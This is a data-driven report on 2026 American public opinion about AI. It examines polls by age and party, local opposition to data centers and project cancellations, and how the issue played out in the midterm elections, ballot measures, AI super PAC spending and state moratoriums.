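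The evidence for young adults is much more consistent, and it supports the Gen Z survey's findings about that generation. Concern rose by eight points in a year on Pew's question, and the belief that AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points on Gallup's question in the Bentley survey. An increase in one small age group might be chance, but two pollsters with separate panels measured similar increases. Gallup's Gen Z survey also found a nine-point rise in anger, though it uses the same Gallup Panel as the Bentley survey, so those two are not fully independent.

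Beliefs about jobs and companies also changed most among the young. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, while the share of all adults who expected this rose from 73% to 79%. The share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. Pew asked about jobs over the next 20 years, and the share of its youngest group who expected fewer rose by 12 points between 2024 and 2026, to the same level as among people aged 30 to 64.

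Americans became more negative about AI even as they came to think it was more capable. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share who said AI was worse than humans at driving a car, giving financial advice or giving medical advice fell by five to seven points between 2023 and 2026. Most of the people who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as a person. People who worry about jobs have more reason to worry if AI is getting better.

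### The same people before and after the spring

Unlike these annual surveys, Annenberg's can isolate changes during the spring of 2026, when the graduation speeches and the "hate wave" article appeared. The center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, and 1,241 of them answered again between June 16 and July 19. Questioning the same people again removes much of the chance variation that comes from drawing a new sample each time.

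The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second. This fall could be due to chance. When Annenberg compared each person's two answers, the average change was a drop of 1.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. That range rules out a large rise, since it extends only to an increase of about two points. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 53% to 47%, but the group had little more than 200 people, so the margin of error for the change is about 12 points.

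Americans as a whole did not come to expect more harm from AI during the months when the backlash became a national story. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points among the same people over the same months, so apparently it can grow sharply without people changing their minds about AI.

Annenberg's respondents also reported using AI less. The share who had used it almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce, even before accounting for the added precision of surveying the same people both times. They seem to conflict with the strongest argument against a backlash, that use keeps growing, but Pew's evidence of growth ended in February.

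Summer vacation may explain part of the decline, since students and teachers had less reason to use AI in June and July. But daily use also fell from 17% to 11% among people 65 and older, few of whom are students or teachers. Some people may have stopped noticing AI that is built into other products, or become less willing to admit to using it. Or use may really have fallen. Two surveys are too few to tell which explanation is right, and a repeat in the winter would help.

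### Party

For most of the past five years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. The Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) describes how that difference disappeared. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Politico's poll in April 2026 found a similar balance on speed, with 49% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 46% of those who had voted for Trump saying that AI was developing too quickly. (Alberto's compilation gives 42% for Trump voters, but the higher figure is the one in Politico's own story.)

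The September AP-NORC poll suggests that the parties have since moved apart. It found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. That 22-point gap is more than twice the nine-point gap in YouGov polling that Axios reported in May.

Nearly all the difference is among Republicans, 68% of whom said "too fast" in May. The Democratic figures are almost identical, at 77% in May and 76% in September. This makes the use of different pollsters a less convincing explanation, because if AP-NORC's question simply produced fewer "too fast" answers, it should have done so among Democrats too. Counting independents who lean Republican as Republicans wouldn't explain AP-NORC's result either, because 69% of YouGov's independents also said "too fast."

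Politics is a plausible reason for the change. Ortutay and Sanders reported that leaders of AI companies had been calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that Trump had resisted because he feared China would get ahead. Republicans who told a pollster in September that AI was moving too fast were disagreeing with the president more openly than they would have been in May. But AP-NORC has no earlier result for the same question, so the evidence that Republicans changed their minds is only suggestive.

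Earlier Pew surveys suggest that views of AI depend partly on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, during which the White House passed from Democratic to Republican control, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. In 2024 the parties were about equally doubtful that companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans doubted it.

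Republicans haven't become more trusting on every measure. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest decline of any political group, though they remained the most trusting. In Annenberg's survey, the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 53% in the winter and 58% in the summer. Among Democrats it was 77% and then 80%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% of all adults in March 2026 said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

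Republicans and Democrats more consistently share support for some kind of control over AI than worry about how fast it is developing. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important goal for the government, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers to both questions. Protecting the environment mattered more to Democrats, while competing with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans.

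A poll that asks only about the pace of AI development can miss people's worries about its effects. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told AP that she expected people to overuse AI and thought it could make them lazy and weaken their personal connections. But she assumed that it would keep progressing whatever anyone did, and said, "the speed doesn't really bother me."

Neither party has gained much from the public's worries. In the September poll, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved. Yet 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

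## Whether opposition has slowed data center construction

People who describe a backlash against AI claim both that Americans dislike it, which polls can show, and that this dislike is depriving the industry of something it needs. The evidence for the second claim is mostly about data centers. Opponents helped stop a record number of projects in early 2026 and more in the summer, while technology companies spent more than ever on construction and equipment.

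Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* explains that data centers use large amounts of land, electricity and cooling water.

### How opponents stop a project

A developer usually needs a local government's permission to build a data center. If the site is farmland, an elected board often has to vote to rezone it, generally after a public hearing. Fortune (2026) reported in January that many boards were still working out whether data centers fit their zoning rules, and that some towns had no zoning at all. Meetings that used to be quiet had filled with angry residents.

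A contested project can end without a vote against it. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a six-building campus that Natelli Investments planned on about 190 acres in Wake County, North Carolina. Residents protested and petitioned over its water use, air pollution and costs. The company then withdrew its applications, citing construction delays caused by changes to the zoning ordinance. Officially the developer ended the project itself, so anyone counting cancellations has to judge how much the protests contributed.

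Residents can also sue. In Prince William County, Virginia, supervisors approved rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a data center complex planned for about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas Civil War battlefield. Opponents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper notice of the public hearing. The project later fell through.

Developers use the courts too. In Saline, Michigan, the township's board refused to rezone land for a $16 billion data center, then settled after the developer sued. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that construction began only weeks after the vote against the project, though it mistakenly says residents cast that vote. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reported that other developers had started fighting back in court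 and were already winning.

Both places had determined opponents, but the outcomes depended on zoning law and on who could afford to keep litigating. A national poll is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular project will survive. Carbon Direct (2026), a climate consulting company, concluded that developers' secrecy and badly run consultation provoke the fastest and most lasting opposition, more than concerns about resources alone. Rogelberg adds that developers have moved beyond established markets such as Northern Virginia to rural areas with little experience of such projects, where a rumor alone has sometimes started a campaign against a data center.

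### Canceled, blocked and delayed

Two trackers supplied most of the figures in the spring coverage. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate and energy news site Heatmap, counts projects canceled after local opposition. It found at least 20 in the first quarter of 2026, worth about $41.7 billion. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, also includes projects that opponents have only delayed. Its report *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects blocked or delayed in the same quarter, worth about $130 billion.

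These totals can't be added together, because a project canceled in February could be on both lists. If Data Center Watch's list includes all of Heatmap Pro's cancellations, the other 55 or so projects, worth about $88 billion, were either blocked by officials or delayed. Some of those may still open. The Next Web's headline, *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026), omits the delays, though the summary below it says "blocked or delayed."

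A third count comes from Carbon Direct, which renamed itself Relae during 2026. In July Carbon Direct listed 46 projects worth $170 billion that opponents had blocked or stalled, or that developers had withdrawn, since January 2024. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reported from the company's next figures that 16 projects were stopped in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. It gave the total value since 2024 as $271 million, which must be an error for billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) put the third-quarter losses at $64 billion, apparently from the same data.

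| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | January–March | Canceled | at least 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Canceled | – | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

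Two rows happen to show $130 billion. One is the value of projects blocked or delayed in the winter, and the other is that of projects canceled in the summer.

The summer figure comes from Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), published in October, which reported at least $260 billion in cancellations since January, half of them in the third quarter. Heatmap described its October investment figures as previously unpublished and based them on a new survey of public records and financial information, so it may have revised the $41.7 billion reported for the first quarter. Subtracting that earlier figure gives about $88 billion for the second quarter, but this estimate may be wrong if the first-quarter figure changed.

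Data Center Watch's count of disrupted projects, however, fell from 75 in the first quarter to 45 in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The average project value was similar in both quarters, at about $1.7 billion and $1.5 billion, so the total value fell mainly because there were fewer projects. The number of opposition groups hardly grew, from 833 to 843, after more than doubling in the first quarter. Disruption therefore did not rise steadily through the year on every measure, although both trackers with third-quarter figures show more cancellations in that quarter than a year earlier.

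Heatmap Pro counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo (2026), and 21 of the 25 came in the second half of the year. Carbon Direct's figures for 2024 and 2025 match these, but it may have taken them from Heatmap Pro, so they are not independent confirmation. Some of the increase occurred because developers were proposing more projects, which gave opponents more to defeat, as Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026) points out.

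The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts because they add up what developers said they would invest, often over many years. Heatmap calls its total a likely undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But the totals can also include projects that developers might never have built, and one big project can dominate a total. For example, if opponents delayed the $100 billion Utah project backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary, its value alone would exceed everything Data Center Watch recorded in the second quarter.

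All three organizations sell information or advice to companies worried about opposition, so they benefit if the problem looks serious. Anyone can check a canceled project against public records, so this incentive is more a reason to be cautious about the causes of cancellations than to dismiss the counts. Heatmap counts projects canceled *after* sustained opposition, and some of them may also have lacked electricity, customers or money.

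### Losses set against growth

The technology companies did not cut their spending. On May 11, six days before the "hate wave" article, the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six large companies, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Lichtenberg reports that Moody's expected them to spend $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. In June Fortune (2026) put the largest technology companies' planned spending for 2026 at $725 billion, and by October Heatmap's figure was more than $800 billion. These estimates cover different groups of companies, so they don't show a steady rise.

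Demand was strong enough to justify the spending. According to Lichtenberg, the three largest cloud companies had added about $700 billion in contracted future revenue in two quarters, and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could not get enough computing power to serve their customers. He wrote that the cloud companies saw a blocked permit as a reason to build elsewhere rather than stop building.

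He estimated that blocked projects were worth between 8% and 20% of a single year's capital spending. Data Center Watch counted $156 billion in projects as blocked or stalled in 2025, which matches the upper estimate at about 20% of Moody's $785 billion figure for capital spending. By October, cancellations totaled $260 billion, nearly a third of $800 billion in annual spending.

Neither fraction measures how much construction was lost, though. A canceled project's value may cover a decade of investment, while capital spending covers one year and pays for computers as well as buildings. A company that loses one site can also spend the money at another. Measuring how much opposition reduced construction would require tracing each canceled project to see whether the developer or its customer built elsewhere.

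Counting projects instead of dollars gives a smaller loss. In January, opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers, according to Bisnow, and about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition ended in cancellation. If that rate had held for all 99, developers would have canceled about 40 projects, or 5% of those planned. By October, Heatmap was reporting that about half of the projects opposed in 2026 had been canceled and that roughly $1 trillion of investment faced meaningful opposition. Contested projects had therefore become somewhat more likely to be canceled, and there were probably more of them.

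TechSpot gives a more alarming proportion, reporting that the projects disrupted in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large ones that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. But an organization that monitors opposition is likely to hear about contested projects before quietly approved ones, so the share of all new projects that were disrupted was probably lower.

The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of power, Gizmodo reported. That is about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF, a research company, expects American data centers to demand in 2035. But it is equal to about 78% of the 5.99 gigawatts of capacity that the property company CBRE counted as under construction at the end of 2025.

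That CBRE figure is the best direct evidence of a slowdown. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* reports that it fell 5.7% from 6.35 gigawatts a year earlier, and attributes the drop to shortages of power and labor as well as local bans on construction. The figure predates the cancellations of 2026.

CBRE's total probably leaves out a lot of construction. SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks building sites by satellite, says the two largest cloud companies alone had more than five gigawatts under construction. If CBRE's total included all of that, it would leave implausibly little, less than one gigawatt, for all other developers in the country combined. SemiAnalysis was disputing a separate estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate, that only about five of the 12 gigawatts due to open in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis sells its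 own data, which gives it a reason to criticize other estimates, but its objection shows that estimates of capacity under construction are too uncertain to reveal a change of a few percent.

Delays also have other causes. Sightline found that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late, but Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that the firm had only nine canceled projects in its database. Clark and Halsey argued that month in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (2026) that aging power grids and slow connections to them were a far greater risk to the boom than opposition. The two causes overlap, since residents worried about their electricity bills may also fight the power lines and gas plants that a data center needs.

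### What the banks warned of

This makes it possible to check the two bank notes in Axios's May article. Morgan Stanley called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint," which in economics means a limit that would change the outcome if it were loosened. Local opposition would fit that definition if companies had the chips and electricity for more data centers and could have built them had residents agreed.

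In May, the semiconductor shortage was probably limiting data center construction more than local opposition was. Lichtenberg reports that Moody's considered the shortage the more acute problem in the near term and had forecast that memory chip prices would rise more than 50% in the first quarter. Higher prices also make capital spending a misleading measure of growth, because a company can spend more without getting more computers.

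But a large data center takes a year or more to build, so a site lost in the summer of 2026 would mostly have supplied computing power in 2027 or later. Chips may be easier to get by then, while a developer that lost its site will have had to start again with another county board. Morgan Stanley's phrase therefore did not yet describe the industry in May, but the third-quarter cancellations make it a more plausible forecast.

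Jefferies had told its clients that the setbacks were hurting investors' confidence. Any loss of confidence was too small to stop lending. The stronger cloud companies had borrowed about $240 billion between September 2025 and Lichtenberg's article in May. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

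Heavy borrowing leaves the companies more exposed if opposition continues to grow. Lichtenberg reports that the three largest have $209 billion in existing lease obligations and another $379 billion in leases that have yet to begin, many of which depend on a developer finishing a particular site on time. The companies may be able to find replacement sites, as investors believe, but those could cost more and open later.

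On the evidence up to October, opposition had stopped many individual projects and probably delayed some growth, but the industry as a whole kept expanding. Axios's claim that the backlash was "already showing signs of slowing the industry" was fair for some places, but in May there was no good evidence that it had reduced total construction. Showing that it has done so since would require better figures on capacity.

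### What opponents object to

In Gallup's March poll, 71% of adults opposed a local data center, including 48% who were strongly opposed. A month later Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half of opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, and about one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or losing land they wanted for other purposes. A similar share mentioned economic costs, including higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself.

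Electricity bills seem to have become a more important reason for opposition since 2025. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) compared Heatmap Pro polls from August 2025 and May 2026, between which opposition to a nearby data center rose from four in ten to seven in ten. The share who blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising power prices went from 28% to more than half. Data centers are only partly to blame, since the average price had already risen by 21% in the two years before ChatGPT's release. But they have raised prices in a few areas, and residents can reasonably fear that more will follow.

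Some researchers think these practical complaints conceal a judgment about AI. In an experiment, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute compared people's reactions to a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant and a landfill. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the warehouse, power plant and landfill, but were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large" when they considered the data center. This suggests that some people mention water because it is an acceptable reason to oppose something they already dislike.

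Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) made the same argument in June, using a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies. Only 8% of opponents lived near a data center. That figure means little without the equivalent for supporters, since few Americans of any opinion may live near one. People can also worry about getting a data center nearby before they have one. Milltown's poll was also unusual in finding more support than opposition, with 38% in favor of a data center near their home and 34% against. The Economist/YouGov poll that ended on June 1 found 24% in favor and 60% against.

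Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between the winter and summer of 2026, but views of AI held steady and so can't explain the increase, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

Annenberg also found that opposition to a local data center was almost the same among people who had not used AI in the past month (64%) and heavy users (60%). The two groups differed much more in their views of AI itself, with 54% of nonusers and 29% of heavy users expecting it to be bad for the country. If opposition to data centers were mainly a reaction to the technology, the gap in opposition should be closer to 25 points than to four.

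These results can be reconciled with the Virginia experiment if people distinguish AI from the companies that sell it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still resent a rich company that wants the county's water and a tax break. That would explain why familiarity with AI improves people's view of it without making them willing to live near a data center.

If most objections are practical, companies may be able to settle some of them with money. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which would total $240 million in a median-sized county, or 1.5% of the price of the Saline project. But 22% would accept only payments above $1 million, and people who accept a rebate in a survey may still oppose a real data center. Residents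 could also take an offer of money as proof that the project is harmful.

### Whether Gen Z's anger plays a part

Linking Gallup's Gen Z survey to the data center cancellations requires other polls, and their results for young people conflict. YouGov found that adults under 30 were more willing than older people to accept a data center nearby. Gallup found no meaningful difference by age in its March poll. Annenberg found that young adults were the most opposed.

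| Poll (2026) | All adults opposed | Ages 18–29 opposed | Older adults opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71% | No meaningful difference by age | No meaningful difference by age |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 60% | 50% | 62% (30 and older) |
| Annenberg, June–July | 61% | 70% | 57% (65 and older) |

In the YouGov poll, 32% of adults under 30 supported a local data center, compared with 22% of older Americans, though half of the younger group opposed one. Taken alone, the higher support among young adults would be evidence against the idea that anger in the generation Gallup surveyed is stopping construction.

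YouGov's opt-in panel may partly explain the result. Like Annenberg, Heatmap Pro found opposition strongest among the young, in its case those aged 18 to 34, in a May poll of 4,118 registered voters. They were also the most likely to blame data centers for power prices, at 67%, compared with 44% of people over 65. On balance, young adults seem to have been at least as opposed as older adults by the summer, though Gallup's result suggests that this may not have been true in March.

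Even on Annenberg's figures, young adults are too small a group to add much to the national total. If their opposition had been 57%, the same as the oldest group's, instead of 70%, total opposition would have been about 58% instead of 61%. Opposition must also have risen among people of other ages, because young adults alone could have produced the 12-point national rise since the winter only if their own opposition had risen by about 60 points.

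Later polls show that opposition kept spreading. TechRadar (2026) reported that a mid-August Heatmap Pro poll found 75% of registered voters opposed to a local data center. Only 4% were strongly in favor, down from 13% a year earlier. With opposition this widespread, a project's opponents can find allies in almost any age group.

The timing also gives little support to the idea that Gen Z's anger caused the cancellations. Cancellations had already accelerated in the second half of 2025, and the Gen Z survey cannot show whether young people became angrier before or after that. Members of Gen Z aged 14 to 17 could not vote for the local officials who approve data centers. Some young adults did join the protests, and their dislike of the industry may have brought in people who would otherwise have ignored a zoning dispute. But Gallup's finding that 18% of Gen Z felt hopeful about AI and 31%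 felt angry does not measure the opposition that stops projects, which includes people of all ages and many who use AI without anger.

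## Whether voters and lawmakers have acted

Public opinion could also slow the AI industry through elections and laws. In 2026, voters in many American towns restricted data centers, and New York paused new ones statewide. But by early December, the main bills in Congress had failed or had not come to a vote. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 3 midterm elections, and several writers attributed part of that victory to anger over data centers.

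### How much the issue mattered to voters

Majorities in polls don't always change elections. Suppose that 70 of every 100 voters oppose data centers and 30 support them, but they all choose their candidate for other reasons. The majority then has no effect on the result. If three of the opponents switch from one candidate to the other over data centers, the margin changes by six points, because each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other. If both candidates oppose data centers, even voters who care about nothing else have no reason to switch.

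Polls gave very different impressions of how much people cared. YouGov's June list of most important issues didn't include AI, so it doesn't measure how important people considered it. In an October NBC News poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Yet exit polls found that a majority considered them a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

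CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Both results can be right because voters can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important.

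NBC's 3% is probably closer to the share of voters who might have switched parties over data centers, though it may be too low. Reason points out that people in the same poll most often named the cost of living as their top concern, and that voters' main worry about data centers is higher electricity prices. Someone angry about a power bill could therefore have named either the cost of living or data centers.

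Many voters also lacked the information to vote on the issue. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), conducted in October, 46% of Americans didn't know where their own House candidate stood on data centers.

### Local votes

The clearest results came from places where people could vote on data centers directly. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

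| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers completely | 5 | Approved |
| Ban some data centers, such as large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Apply zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for certain large developments | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
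| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezone land or permit data centers on it | 5 | Rejected |
| Uphold terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, were the exception, turning down the review requirement in the last measure. The wording of the other measures can't explain the results, because people approved limits on data centers and rejected permission for them. Six local votes earlier in 2026 had also gone against data centers, and three more votes were scheduled for December, two in Arkansas and one in North Dakota.

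These places are not a fair sample of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A town is also more likely to hold such a vote if it already has an active group of opponents. But opposition in Ohio went well beyond those towns. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

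Opposition probably also led to the defeat of four council members in Festus, Missouri, earlier in the year, a week after the council approved a data center. The timing suggests the data center was a cause, though council members can lose for other reasons, and voting them out doesn't by itself undo the approval.

On a single day, voters approved 20 local bans or pauses on data centers. Axios's line about AI "losing in a landslide" comes close to describing those results. They fit less well with Andy Hall's comparison to social media, which Americans disliked without doing much about it. However, the votes were about data centers rather than AI itself.

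### The elections to Congress

Aronoff (2026) reported in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, an article for The New Republic, that Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats by November 6. Data centers were prominent in several of the races Democrats won. Sherrod Brown called Ohio's Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and defeated him. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham after running ads about "Data Center Darline."

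Texas elected a Democratic senator, James Talarico, who wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. It also elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock (2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Chow (2026) concluded in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races.

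Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to test whether AI had influenced voters, using its ratings of lawmakers' records on AI. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated by the day after the election, 13 were "AI boosters." But that result is hard to interpret without knowing the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If 80% of them were boosters and voters had ignored AI, about 12 of the 15 losers would still have been boosters.

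There were plenty of other reasons for Republicans to lose. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices for groceries, housing and health care, the war in Iran and its effect on gas prices, and the usual midterm losses of a president's party. Exit polls by CBS News (2026) also pointed to the economy. Bonatesta reported that by November 5 Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, while Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. A swing that broad suggests national causes, because only some districts had a dispute over a data center.

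In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue that the Democratic victory and the votes against data centers were related. In their August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data center. They conclude that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses, a more cautious claim than the headline makes.

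CBS News reported that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but that could have happened even if nobody had changed their vote. If an electorate were split evenly between Democrats and Republicans and everyone voted for their own party, the Massachusetts figures would make 59% of opponents Democratic voters (76 out of every 128). CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republicans, because party loyalty or other issues mattered more to them.

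A poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, which has an interest in the result, gave Democrats a 21-point lead on data centers among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In the September AP-NORC poll, Democrats led Republicans by only two points on which party people trusted to handle AI. The polls covered different groups, but the contrast suggests that the Democratic advantage was on data centers more than on AI.

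Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average scores on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but that Republicans were far more supportive of data centers.

There is little evidence from advertising that the issue won races. Politico counted 579 ads that mentioned data centers in the closest House, Senate and governors' races. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. According to an analysis posted on social media and cited by Reason, Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving Democrats less to campaign on. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to run these ads, in which case they would have done worse anyway.

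An Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters found that young voters were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to support Trump in 2024, PBS News reported. The shift is consistent with Gen Z's anger about AI, but also with the unhappiness about the economy that young adults had expressed in the summer. Linking it to AI would require evidence that young people who were angry about AI were more likely than other young people to change their votes or turn out.

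### What would show that data centers decided a race

A better test would compare similar places with and without a data center dispute. A researcher could take precincts near a contested site and others like them in the same state, then measure how far each group moved toward Democrats between 2024 and 2026:

estimated effect = swing in contested precincts − swing in similar precincts

If Democrats gained nine points in the contested precincts and seven in the others, the estimate would be two points. Subtracting the swing in the other precincts removes the effect of national causes such as prices and the war. The comparison also requires that the two groups moved together in earlier elections, because developers often choose rural land, and rural voters may have been changing their minds for other reasons.

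Aronoff suggests that a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's second congressional district shows the part data centers played. That district would be a good place to start such a comparison, but one result in a landslide can't establish the cause. A simpler check would be to use the ballot measures to count the precincts that supported both a ban and a Republican candidate. A large number would confirm that people can act against data centers without changing parties.

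### Campaign money from the AI industry

The industry also tried to influence the elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First, which is separate from the polling firm of the same name, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

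Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other competitive race, and Graham lost. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or Public First lost. If voters had mainly been punishing support for the industry, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better. Their losses suggest that party mattered more than the source of the money.

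Krugman wrote in June that most of the industry's efforts to help friendly politicians and defeat critics had failed, and that taking AI money was "beginning to look politically toxic." The November results seem to support him. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

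But much of that money came from cryptocurrency companies. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts their spending against Brown in Ohio at $64 million. If the earlier total includes all of it, the losing sides in the other races received about $11 million, less than the winning sides did. So the combined figures are poor evidence about AI money alone.

A super PAC's own win rate can be even more misleading. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, said it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was already a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, according to Stan, so its win rate would be a poor measure of its influence.

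Krugman's claim therefore holds for the most prominent general election race but not for the primary against Bores. Sam Altman made a similar claim in October, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The South Carolina race shows that an opponent could exploit a candidate's ties to the industry, but not that the money was toxic, since Graham might have lost without those ties.

### Moratoriums and bills

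New York went further than any other state when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, approved a one-year moratorium on new data center projects. Politico called the moratorium the first of its kind. Maine came close to enacting a statewide moratorium, and voters there approved three local six-month moratoriums and one partial ban in November.

Politico presents New York's moratorium as part of a response to worsening public opinion, though it doesn't quote Hochul giving that reason. The influence of opinion is easier to see among some Republicans, because they were departing from Trump's strong support for data centers. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a pause on construction in August. That month the Republican Senate campaign committee warned the industry that Husted could lose his seat over data centers.

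Husted then sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, a federal bill on how data centers affect electricity bills. Politico describes it as an attempt to respond to public anger, but it would only have asked states to consider whether to act. The House passed it in September, but the Senate did not. Trump relied on voluntary agreements in which technology companies promised to build or supply their own power, and in October he urged developers to pay communities a "dividend."

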